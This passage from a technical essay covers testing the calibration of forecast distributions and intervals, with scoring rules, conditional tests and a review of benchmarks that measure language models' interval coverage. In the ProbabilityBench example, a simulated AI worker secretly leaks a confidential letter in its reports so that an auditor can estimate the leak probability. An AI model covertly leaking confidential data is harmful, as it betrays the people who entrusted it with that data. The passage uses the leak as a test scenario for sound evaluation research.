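independent cases. For p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.85 the bracket is (0.588 + 0.300)/0.05 = 17.8, and n is about 316.

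| True coverage of 90% intervals | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 88% | 1,860 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 80% | 86 |
| 75% | 41 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for the smaller samples. Detecting an error half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A test set of 100 questions is therefore large enough to detect gross overconfidence, but too small to establish that coverage is within a few points of its target.

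Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 10,000 cases, the exact test rejects 90% intervals that contain fewer than about 8,941 outcomes. It would reject a model with 89% true coverage about nine times in ten, although few users would care about a one-point shortfall. Valentin suggests stating a tolerance in advance. If two points are acceptable, the evaluator rejects only when the count is below the lower limit for 88% coverage, about 8,736, or above the upper limit for 92% coverage.

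### Passing the tests without knowledge

A forecaster can meet a coverage target without knowing anything about the questions. It can get exactly 90% coverage by answering "between minus infinity and plus infinity" on nine questions out of ten and, on the tenth, giving an interval that is empty or too absurd to contain the outcome. If half of the absurd intervals are far too high and half are far too low, the misses on each side balance as well.

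A similar trick produces a flat PIT histogram. For each question about a silver deficit, the forecaster draws a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1, then gives probability U to a deficit of minus one trillion ounces and probability 1 − U to plus one trillion. For every plausible outcome y, F(y) = U, so the PIT is uniform. Checking more quantile levels will not reveal the problem, and neither will any test of pooled PIT values.

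These forecasts are easy to spot by eye, but a forecaster can also pass with plausible numbers if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved this for the probabilities of yes-or-no events. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. Nature can defeat any forecaster that cannot randomise, for example by making it rain exactly when the stated probability of rain is below one half, so that the stated probabilities cannot match the observed frequencies. But if the forecaster may randomise, some method that uses no knowledge of the weather brings the two as close together as desired in the long run, whatever sequence Nature picks.

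Unconditional quantile calibration is even easier to achieve and requires no randomness. Ding and colleagues describe a simple rule, the quantile tracker, that raises the stated quantile after an outcome above it and lowers it otherwise. Suppose a forecaster of benchmark scores between 0 and 100 starts with a 0.9-quantile of 0, adds 4.5 points whenever a score exceeds the stated quantile, and subtracts 0.5 points whenever it doesn't. After T scores, the share at or below the quantile stated for them can differ from 0.9 by at most 21/T, according to the bound Ding and colleagues give. After 1,000 scores, that share must be between 87.9% and 92.1%, whatever order the scores came in. Ding and colleagues' own method extends the guarantee to many levels at once without letting the quantiles cross.

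A language model cannot use these learning rules if it answers all the questions before seeing any outcomes. But the rules show that passing a calibration test is not evidence of skill, even when the forecasts look reasonable.

### Scores that also reward sharpness

The remedy is to report a proper scoring rule alongside the calibration tests. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true distribution, so widening or narrowing an interval does not reduce the penalty on average.

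For a central interval from l to u with a stated miss rate δ, the interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/δ)(l − y) if y < l,
S = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,
S = (u − l) + (2/δ)(y − u) if y > u.

For a 90% interval, δ is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. Suppose a model's 90% interval for the silver deficit runs from −21 to 61 million ounces. If the deficit is 35 million, the score is the width, 82. If it is 70 million, which is 9 million above the interval, the score is 82 + 20 × 9 = 262.

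The factor 2/δ makes the score proper. Raising the upper end u by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and reduces the penalty by 2/δ times that amount whenever the outcome lies above u. The expected increase and reduction are equal when P(Y > u) = δ/2, which is where the upper end of a central interval should be. The same argument applies to the lower end.

Under this score, the forecaster with nine unlimited intervals has an infinite average. Replacing those intervals with ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 million ounces hardly helps, since each would score 2,000. The model that mixes narrow and wide forecasts also does worse than a forecaster who always states the correct standard normal distribution. Both have 90% coverage, but the expected score of the model's 90% intervals is 6.5, compared with 4.1 for the forecaster's.

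The pinball loss, which Piskorz and colleagues used to train their probes, is a proper score for a single quantile. The loss per unit of error is τ if the outcome is above the stated τ-quantile and 1 − τ if it is below. The interval score is 2/δ times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends. For a longer list of quantiles, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) uses the weighted interval score, which is twice the average pinball loss under the paper's choice of weights. For the five silver quantiles from the previous section (−21, 3, 20, 37 and 61) and a deficit of 35 million ounces, the losses are 2.8, 8, 7.5, 0.5 and 1.3. Their average is 4.02, so the weighted interval score is 8.04 million ounces.

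With ever more evenly spaced levels, this score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole curve F with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function,

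CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

If a forecast has mean 20 and standard deviation 25 and the outcome is 35, then z = 0.6 and the CRPS is 25 × (0.271 + 0.666 − 0.564) = 9.3 million ounces. A forecast that puts all its probability on one number has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so an evaluator can compare single-number answers and full distributions on the same scale.

The CRPS can distinguish between forecasters that a PIT histogram cannot tell apart. In the weather simulation, the ideal forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.56 and the climatological forecaster's is 0.80, although both have flat PIT histograms.

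Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the same point with the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Like the logarithmic score, it splits into a calibration error and a refinement term, here the variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast. A forecaster can eliminate the calibration error without expertise, but reducing the refinement term requires grouping days with similar outcomes. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

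Unlike coverage, a proper score has no universal target. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even the best forecaster's Brier score is about 0.25. An evaluator has to compare a model's score with another score on the same questions, such as that of a baseline that always states the long-run distribution of outcomes.

Proper scores can also rank two wrong forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60, and the other has a mean of 80 and is sharper. The first gets the better logarithmic score because it gives slightly more probability to exactly 190, but the second gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. The second might have been more useful to a hospital planning beds. The logarithmic score suits users for whom an outcome that the forecast had given almost no probability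 would be especially harmful.

The interval score, the pinball loss and the CRPS are all in the units of the question, so in an average over questions with different units, an error of 10 million ounces of silver would far outweigh an error of 0.01 bits per byte. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the interval score to the logarithms of the bounds and outcomes, which turns absolute errors into relative ones and keeps the score proper. When logarithms can't be used because a value might be negative, as with a deficit that might turn out to be a surplus, an evaluator can report scores separately for each type of question.

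## Testing whether the stated distributions hold case by case

A direct test of auto-calibration needs many cases with the same stated distribution, and such cases are rare. If a model states five quantiles of a benchmark score as different whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are about 79 million possible lists. A thousand questions may well produce a thousand different lists, each with only one outcome to compare it with.

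Adding more questions doesn't help if every forecast is new. Suppose one value is drawn in advance from each distribution the model could state, and that value is the outcome whenever the model states that distribution. The forecasts are then badly miscalibrated, because each one spreads its probability over many values when only one can occur. But if no forecast occurs twice, the data look exactly like fresh random draws. A test that rejects perfect forecasts 5% of the time will therefore also reject these 5% of the time, averaged over the possible advance draws.

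A laboratory can run the same training change 20 times and obtain 20 PIT values for one stated distribution. But a country's silver demand in 2027 happens only once, so the evaluator has to pool similar cases and assume that what holds for the pool holds for each forecast in it. Resin and colleagues recommend combining checks based on different kinds of calibration, since each kind misses some calibration errors.

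### PIT histograms within groups

The simplest substitute is to divide the cases into a few groups and run the usual PIT tests in each. The groups can be based on the forecast, for example by separating stated medians above and below 50, or on facts known beforehand, such as the type of task. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any outcomes.

Grouping cases by their stated median can work well, as the model with two task types shows. On type A tasks, its stated distribution is uniform from 20 to 60, but the scores are uniform from 20 to 40. On type B tasks, its stated distribution is uniform from 40 to 80, but the scores are uniform from 60 to 80. Its pooled PIT histogram is flat, yet every PIT is below 0.5 among the cases with a stated median of 40. With only 20 such cases, a calibrated model would produce that result about once in a million tries.

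Grouping by forecast width, another common choice, would reveal nothing here because every forecast is 40 points wide. An evaluator who doesn't know where to look can use an algorithm to search for faults. The method in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), designed for forecasts of a mean, first learns where violations are likely and then tests for them. In simulations it had more power than an earlier test of full auto-calibration, although it checks only a necessary part of that condition. In any such search, the evaluator should look for faults in one part of the data and test for them in another.

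Testing coverage in more groups requires more cases. Telling 80% coverage from 90% takes about 86 cases with one group. With five groups and a Bonferroni correction, the same formula gives about 123 cases per group, or 615 in all.

### Reliability diagrams for quantiles and thresholds

A reliability diagram does not require choosing groups by hand. It plots the stated value of one feature of the forecast, such as the median, against the value that would have been right for cases with that stated value. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

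When every stated median is different, the evaluator has to estimate the right value from neighbouring cases. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which assumes only that the right value never falls as the stated value rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits the regression. Suppose a model states medians of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 for five tasks, and the scores are 35, 52, 44, 41 and 70. The middle three scores fall as the stated medians rise, so the algorithm pools them and uses their median, 44, as the estimate for all three tasks.

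1. Take each score as the first estimate for its own case: 35, 52, 44, 41, 70.
2. The estimates fall from 52 to 44, so pool those two cases. Any number from 44 to 52 is a median of the pair, and by convention the lower one, 44, becomes their shared estimate.
3. The next estimate, 41, is still lower, so pool all three cases. The median of 52, 44 and 41 is 44.
4. The estimates are now 35, 44, 44, 44 and 70. They never fall, so the algorithm stops.

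The diagram plots these estimates against the stated medians. For another quantile level, the algorithm takes that quantile of each pool instead of the median. For a threshold diagram, it codes scores at or below the threshold as 1 and the rest as 0, then takes the share of ones in each pool. The data determine the pools, so two evaluators with the same cases draw the same diagram.

The two-type model states only two different medians, and with plenty of data the fit simply returns the true quantiles for each:

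| Quantile level | Type A: stated | Type A: actual | Type B: stated | Type B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 22 | 44 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 38 | 76 | 78 |

The median diagram shows the fault. When the model's stated median is 40, the correct median is 30, and when it is 60, the correct median is 70. The line through these points is twice as steep as the diagonal, so the model's forecasts differ between the two kinds of task in the right direction, but only by half as much as they should. A threshold diagram at 50 shows the same fault, where a stated 75% chance of scoring at most 50 should be 100%, and a stated 25% chance should be zero.

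Economists have long used a straight-line version of this check for forecasts of the mean. They regress the outcome on the forecast and test whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one, a method that *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) traces to Mincer and Zarnowitz in 1969. For the two-type model, this regression gives an intercept of −50 and a slope of 2. Fitting a line takes less data than fitting an isotonic curve, but it can miss nonlinear miscalibration.

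An isotonic fit cannot decrease, so if outcomes fall as the forecasts rise, it becomes a horizontal line. This would happen with the sign-reversed weather forecaster, who predicts high values when low ones are likely. The line is far from the diagonal, so the miscalibration is still visible in the diagram even though the fit rests on the false assumption that outcomes do not fall as forecasts rise.

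Even a perfect forecaster's curve will deviate from the diagonal by chance. To show how far, the evaluator can draw an artificial outcome from each stated distribution, refit the curve to those outcomes, repeat this many times and shade the range that contains 90% of the curves at each point. Because the 90% applies to each point separately, a calibrated forecaster's curve can easily leave the band somewhere. If a model states only a single quantile, the evaluator has no distribution to draw from. In that situation, Gneiting and Resin reshuffle the forecast errors among the cases, which they call a crude alternative. This method requires the errors to be independent of the stated quantile, a condition that the two-type model violates.

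Quantile and threshold diagrams cannot detect every fault. The forecaster whose two distributions share a lower half passes them all, because every diagram pools the two forecasts at low values, where their errors cancel.

### Splitting the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution at once, and an evaluator can work out how much of it comes from miscalibration. This takes two more sets of forecasts for the same cases. One set replaces each forecast with a recalibrated version, the distribution that outcomes actually follow after forecasts like it. The other states the overall distribution of outcomes every time. With their mean scores written as CRPS(recalibrated) and CRPS(overall),

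miscalibration = CRPS − CRPS(recalibrated),
discrimination = CRPS(overall) − CRPS(recalibrated),
uncertainty = CRPS(overall),

and the mean CRPS equals miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Uncertainty measures how hard the outcomes are to predict and doesn't depend on the forecaster. Discrimination measures how much the forecasts help to tell cases apart once somebody has corrected them.

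For three forecasters of the two task types, in benchmark points:

| Forecaster | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right distribution for each type | 3.33 | 0 | 8.33 | 11.67 |
| Two-type model | 6.67 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 11.67 |
| Overall distribution every time | 11.67 | 0 | 0 | 11.67 |

The two-type model discriminates as well as the forecaster who is always right. Half of its score comes from miscalibration, which recalibration could remove without any more information about the tasks.

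Recalibration is difficult when all the forecasts differ, because grouping identical forecasts leaves only one case in each group. The recalibrated forecast is then the outcome itself, and the entire score counts as miscalibration. If the right forecaster's cases came in groups of m identical forecasts, its estimated miscalibration would average 3.33/m points instead of zero, which is 0.07 points with 50 cases in each group.

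Arnold and colleagues recalibrate with isotonic distributional regression, which extends the isotonic fit from single numbers to whole distributions. If one forecast is at least as high as another at every quantile level, its fitted distribution must also be at least as high as the other's. The method puts no such constraint on pairs of forecasts that cross, such as a narrow and a wide one with the same centre.

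This method detects the miscalibration of the forecaster whose two distributions share a lower half. One forecast is never below the other, and its outcomes also tend to be higher, so with enough data the regression recovers the true distribution of outcomes for each forecast. The miscalibration is 0.42 points. Older methods recalibrate at each threshold or quantile level separately and add up the results, which gives zero miscalibration for this forecaster, as the diagrams do.

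*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) splits the interval score in the same way, which extends the check to models that state only intervals. The two-type model's 90% intervals have exactly 90% coverage on each task type, yet miscalibration accounts for 19 of its 38 points on this score. The recalibrated intervals, 21 to 39 on type A and 61 to 79 on type B, have the same coverage and are half as wide.

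### Comparing the realised score with the expected one

A stated distribution F also implies an expected score. If outcomes come from F, the expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws from F. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is σ/√π, so a normal forecast of the silver deficit with a standard deviation of 25 million ounces has an expected CRPS of 14.1 million ounces. If the deficit turns out to be 15 million ounces above the forecast's mean, the realised CRPS is 9.3 million ounces.

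Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, turn this comparison into a test of auto-calibration. For each case they compute

D = realised score − expected score.

If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, D averages zero, and a t-test checks whether it does. A positive average means the forecasts do worse than their stated distributions imply, which suggests overconfidence, while a negative average suggests underconfidence. The test works with any proper score. It also works for forecasts of several numbers at once, where the ordinary PIT is not uniform even for a perfect forecaster.

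Comparing realised with expected CRPS is useful for a model whose stated spread is unreliable, such as the earlier one mixing narrow and wide forecasts of standard normal outcomes. Its narrow forecasts, which make up 24% of the total, have an expected CRPS of 0.28 and a realised average of 0.61. Its wide forecasts have an expected CRPS of 1.13 and a realised average of 0.66. Overall, D, the realised score minus the expected score, averages −0.28, so the t-test would indicate underconfidence. Plotting realised against expected scores is more informative because it shows that the model's stated confidence varies fourfold while its accuracy hardly varies.

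The test detects no problem in the two-type model. The expected CRPS of a uniform distribution 40 points wide is 40/6, or 6.67, and the realised average is also 6.67. The two figures also agree within each type, so splitting the cases by type doesn't help. The CRPS of a symmetric forecast depends only on how far the outcome is from the centre, not on which side it falls. On type A tasks, the scores all fall below the stated centre of 40, but their distances from it are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, as the forecast implies.

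Knüppel and colleagues have a second version of the test, which usually has more power. For each forecast, it computes the probability that an outcome drawn from the forecast would score at least as well as the realised one, then checks whether these probabilities are uniformly distributed. For symmetric forecasts and the CRPS, this probability is |2F(Y) − 1|, the folded PIT, so this version also misses the fault.

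A different scoring rule can expose the miscalibration, such as the Brier score for whether a task's score is at most 50. The two-type model always gives this a probability of either 75% or 25%, so its expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. Its actual Brier score is 0.25² = 0.06, because the more likely outcome always occurs. The CRPS doesn't show this difference because it adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and at others, such as 30, the model does worse than expected by enough to cancel it.

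### Why evaluators should not group by outcome

These methods all group cases by the forecast or by facts known beforehand. Grouping by what happened afterwards makes well-calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster states the right distribution for every task, uniform from 20 to 40 on type A and from 60 to 80 on type B, and an evaluator reviews only the tasks with scores above 75. These are all type B tasks, whose stated median is 70. Every score is above the median, by 7.5 points on average, and every PIT is above 0.75.

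Suppose a rival forecaster adds 8 points to every forecast. On the selected tasks, its median of 78 is off by 1.3 points on average, so it looks far better than the right forecaster. Over all the tasks, however, the rival's average error is 8.2 points, compared with 5.0 for the right forecaster.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) found the same reversal in a simulation. A "perfect" forecaster stated the true distribution each time, and an "extremist" stated it shifted upwards by 2.5 units. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean CRPS was 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 0.96 and 0.79 respectively. Calibration determines how outcomes should be distributed given the forecast, but no similar rule exists for forecasts given the outcome.

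*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects to be questioned about their forecasts only after a crisis has a reason to keep predicting one. A collection of a language model's most embarrassing misses is flawed evidence for the same reason, because it also selects cases by their outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have some such misses if it answers enough questions.

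Evaluators who care most about high values can instead use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which keeps every case but adds up the squared differences only over thresholds in that range. With thresholds of 75 and above, the right forecaster averages 0.26 over all tasks and the rival 0.87, which restores the correct ranking.

There is also a legitimate way to look at calibration within a range of outcomes. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, restrict the forecast to the range as well as the outcomes. For a range from a to b, their definition has two parts:

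- Among outcomes in the range, the conditional PIT, (F(Y) − F(a))/(F(b) − F(a)), is uniform.
- The average stated probability of landing in the range equals the share of outcomes that do.

Every auto-calibrated forecaster meets both conditions. Restricted to scores above 75, the right forecaster's distribution for type B tasks is uniform from 75 to 80, which matches the actual scores. The rival's is uniform from 75 to 88, so its conditional PIT never exceeds 0.38. The rival also gives type B tasks a 65% chance of scoring above 75, when the true chance is 25%.

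The two-type model shows why both conditions are needed. For scores above 65, it meets the first because its forecast and the true distribution are both flat between 65 and 80, which makes the conditional PIT uniform. It fails the second because it gives type B tasks a 37.5% chance of scoring above 65, and 75% of them do.

Wessel and Allen also correct forecasts to meet the definition. They divide the possible outcomes into ranges, use past conditional PIT values to reshape the forecast within each range, and then rescale the ranges so that their average probabilities match the observed frequencies. They tested this on forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020. Prices sometimes fall below zero when supply exceeds demand, and the original forecasts exaggerated how far below zero they would fall, although the pooled PIT values were almost uniform. The correction reduced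 the calibration error among negative prices from 0.061 to 0.005, while ordinary recalibration of the pooled PIT gave an error of 0.064. The mean CRPS was slightly worse with the correction, at 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour instead of 2.65.

### What no amount of grouping can guarantee

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, prove how little can be guaranteed about individual cases without assumptions. If a method that builds prediction intervals from past data must guarantee 90% coverage at every value of the facts known about a case, whatever the true distribution is, and those facts vary continuously, then its intervals must have infinite average length. This is because outcomes could change suddenly at a value missing from the data.

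Asking for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases hardly helps. Intervals with 99% overall coverage would guarantee it, because even if all the misses, 1% of cases, fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues show that no method can do essentially better than this. For a normal distribution, 99% intervals are 57% longer than 90% intervals. Similar impossibility results apply to the conditional mean and median, according to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025).

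The imaginary world with outcomes drawn in advance shows that the obstacle in these theorems also applies to testing, which the theorems don't cover. The guarantee is achievable, however, for a limited collection of groups fixed beforehand, so an evaluator has good reason to publish the list and claim calibration only for the groups on it.

When an evaluator checks more groups, noise can more easily look like miscalibration. Suppose a model's 90% intervals are exactly right and an evaluator checks them in ten groups of 20 cases. Observed coverage will differ from 90% by about 5 percentage points in a typical group, and the chance that at least one group has coverage of 75% or less is more than one in three.

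Multicalibration is the formal version of checking many groups. For yes-or-no forecasts, it requires the stated probabilities to be right within every group in a fixed collection, and the groups may overlap. For example, among credit applicants in a given sector with a stated default risk of 20%, 20% should default. A forecaster who always states the overall default rate is calibrated but usually isn't multicalibrated, because some sectors are riskier than others.

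On real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much of a measured multicalibration error is noise. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds in which the probabilities are known exactly. In one, an AI worker gives each of its reports a random 16-letter identifier, and half of the time it secretly writes a confidential letter at a certain position. Suppose an auditor knows only that the confidential letter is one of eight, and sees one of those eight at that position. This always happens if the worker leaked the letter, and 8/26 of the time by chance if it didn't, so the probability of a leak is 1/(1 + 8/26), or 76.5%. The other two worlds concern peer review and company defaults.

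Dai and colleagues then measured multicalibration error in the peer review and default worlds, using ten probability bins and about 50 groups in each world. For every combination of group and bin, they averaged the difference between outcome and stated probability and multiplied the average by that combination's share of the cases. They took the largest absolute value as the error. When the forecaster stated the true probabilities, its real error was zero, but its measured error was positive at every sample size they tried, because the largest of some 500 noisy numbers is almost never zero. The measured error shrank as the samples grew.

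Exact probabilities also let researchers score forecasters without outcomes. Dai and colleagues showed 16 models 25 example cases with their outcomes, then compared the models by their average divergence from the true probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. More examples did not always help. In peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with 50.

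With real outcomes, the evaluator can use simulation to estimate how much error to expect from noise. The evaluator draws one outcome from each stated distribution, computes the same measure of miscalibration, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the value measured on the real outcomes is larger than 95% of the simulated values, that is evidence against the forecasts. The same procedure works for the worst group, the miscalibration part of the CRPS and the largest gap in a reliability diagram, provided that the real outcomes are as independent of one another as the simulated ones.

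## How language models' stated intervals have done, and what correcting them fixes

Language models' intervals contain the true value much less often than they should. Nearly all the evidence concerns coverage at one or a few confidence levels, and it comes from several kinds of question. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for forecasts of events in the news, and Epstein and colleagues asked for order-of-magnitude estimates. Renda and colleagues asked about averages and percentages computed from large datasets, as did Hobor, Brcic and colleagues in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026). Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked about human lifespans in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). In *CausalDS* (2026), Leban, Saarinen and Sun gave models data and asked them to estimate causal effects.

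| Study | Size | Main result | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 11 models, 1,000 questions | 90% intervals covered 61.5% to 79.1% | Coverage, mostly at 90% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 3 small models, 500 test questions | 99% intervals covered 65% on average | Coverage at four levels from 90% to 99.8% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 11 models, 400 questions | 95% intervals covered 9% to 44% | Coverage at 95% |
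| Leban and colleagues | 12 models, 2,231 intervals | 95% intervals covered 39% | Coverage at 95%, overall and by noise level |
| Renda and colleagues | 6 models, 178 questions | Too many true values in the lowest quarter of the forecast | PIT in four bins, and the CRPS |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, 808 lifespan questions | Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones | Stated probabilities, grouped by their value and by difficulty |

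### Forecasts and estimates

Qin and Andriushchenko built their benchmark, QuantSightBench, from news-article questions whose answers emerged between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest. If the questions are independent, chance accounts for only about 2.5 points either way, which is too little to explain even the best model's shortfall. Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals. Their coverage was too low at every level, and the gap widened as the level rose.

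A model's intervals can miss often whether they are narrow or wide. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the outcome slightly less often than GPT-5.4's (74.6%), but its interval score was clearly better because its intervals lay closer to the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but contained only 68.0% of outcomes.

Coverage also fell as the true values grew. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. But grouping questions by their true values can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, because the largest values include a disproportionate number of questions on which the model guessed too low. The distortion is small if models nearly always get the order of magnitude right, but this breakdown cannot show whether they do. Grouping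 questions by the stated median, which models were also asked to give, would be a fair test.

Epstein and colleagues built their FermiEval benchmark from power-of-ten questions in a school science competition. A model states its interval as two whole exponents. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals covered 63% of the answers, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%, so asking for more certainty made almost no difference to coverage. Because the answers are whole exponents, correct intervals would usually cover somewhat more than their stated level, so the shortfall is slightly worse than it looks.

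Hobor and colleagues found the lowest coverage. They used statistics about personality, health and jobs that they had computed themselves and that are unlikely to appear in print, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. The wording of their prompts may explain part of the result. In their example prompt, they ask for "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as a survey's sampling error. That error is much smaller than the model's own uncertainty about the answer. Renda and colleagues explicitly ask for the uncertainty about the population figure in their benchmark's prompts.

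Leban and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each task has a story and a table of data simulated from a known causal model, so the researchers know the true effect exactly. The AI system writes and runs code, then reports an estimate with a 95% interval. Coverage was 79% when the data contained clean measurements and 29% at the highest noise level. The researchers set the noise before the models answered, so this comparison avoids the problem of grouping by outcome. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 46%. Each model attempted every task three times, so the 2,231 intervals come from far fewer tasks and the percentages are less precise than that total suggests.

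### A coarse test of the whole distribution

Only Renda and colleagues tested full distributions. They divided each stated distribution into quarters and counted how many true values fell in each, which gives a PIT histogram with four bins. All the models tended to overestimate, so the lowest quarter held more than 25% of the true values. On questions about company finance, the highest quarter also held too many, producing the U shape typical of forecasts that are too narrow. The three subject areas have only 43 to 74 questions each, so a quarter's share can differ from 25% by 10 to 13 points by chance alone.

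The best models were underconfident about jobs and salaries, and overconfident about health and company finance. In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. To include 80% of the true values, intervals around these models' forecasts had to extend between 1 and 2.5 of their stated standard deviations from the mean.

Renda and colleagues also compared each model's CRPS, where lower is better, with that of a simple statistical estimate based on five randomly drawn data points. The ratio of o4-mini's score to the estimate's was 1.01 for company finance, 1.17 for health and 2.42 for jobs, so the model did no better than the estimate in any of these areas, despite being trained on much of the public internet.

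The study also tested whether models were more accurate when they stated a smaller standard deviation. They were on health questions, but not reliably on the other two subjects. This is the closest the study comes to a conditional test, but it only shows whether the stated spreads rank the cases correctly, not whether they are the right size.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Part of this hard-easy effect can be a statistical artefact, because if researchers call a question hard when many answers to it were wrong, they are grouping the cases by outcome.

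Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they set beforehand. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model estimates the age at death. The model then states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. US life tables give the true probability for any estimate, so the comparison doesn't need individual outcomes and avoids their sampling noise.

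| Guess must be within | Average stated probability | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

These errors can cancel in a pooled test. Suppose 32% of the questions in a benchmark are hard, with a margin of one year, and 68% are easy, with a margin of 20 years. The average stated and true probabilities would then both be about 66%. The models would look calibrated, although they are overconfident by 25 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 12 on the easy ones. The same models would look overconfident on a benchmark with a larger share of hard questions and underconfident on one with a smaller share.

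On the actual benchmark, OpenAI's o3 stated probabilities that averaged 54.1%, and the true ones averaged 54.2%, but it was more overconfident on harder questions. Michael and colleagues measured this effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The slope was 0.19 for o3 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older model without extended reasoning.

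LifeEval gives a range and asks for its probability, whereas an interval question gives a probability and asks for a range. If the same effect holds for interval questions, intervals will be too narrow on hard questions and too wide on easy ones. QuantSightBench offers some support, since coverage was about 86% when a model searched for articles once before answering but 65% after five rounds of searching. Models probably search longer when a question is hard, and grouping cases by the number of rounds is fair because that number is known before the outcome. However, these figures pool all 11 models, so part of the difference could arise if the worse forecasters also search more.

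The effect also makes studies hard to compare. If one model's intervals cover 79% of news outcomes and another's cover 44% of obscure statistics, the two models may still be equally good at judging their own uncertainty, because the second set of questions may be harder.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

If each answer reflects only a randomly placed slice of the model's distribution, as Epstein and colleagues hypothesize with their "perception tunnel", the shortfall can be calculated. When the slice holds a share β of the probability, the central interval with stated level c holds a share c of the slice, so

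coverage = c × β,

provided the full distribution is itself right. If β is 0.65, the coverage of 90%, 95% and 99% intervals should be 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4%. GPT-4o-mini's actual figures of 63%, 59% and 64% are close to this. The formula also implies that the shortfall grows with the stated level, as it did in QuantSightBench.

But a model that gave nearly the same range whatever level the user requested would show the same flat coverage. A sharper test is to ask the model one question many times. If the tunnel hypothesis holds with β = 0.65, the lower end of its 90% interval should vary between the 0.03- and 0.38-quantiles of the full distribution. If the model gives almost the same narrow range every time, the hypothesis is wrong for that model, and combining its repeated answers will not recover the missing tails.

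In the causal tasks, Leban and colleagues found that 72% of the intervals that missed the true value were centred close to it but were too short. The typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide. The models usually obtained their intervals from standard statistical formulas or from bootstrapping, which recomputes an estimate on resampled data. These methods can capture the sampling error in the last step of an analysis but leave out errors from earlier steps, such as reconstructing a badly measured variable. This would explain why coverage falls as measurements get noisier, although successful answers used similar methods.

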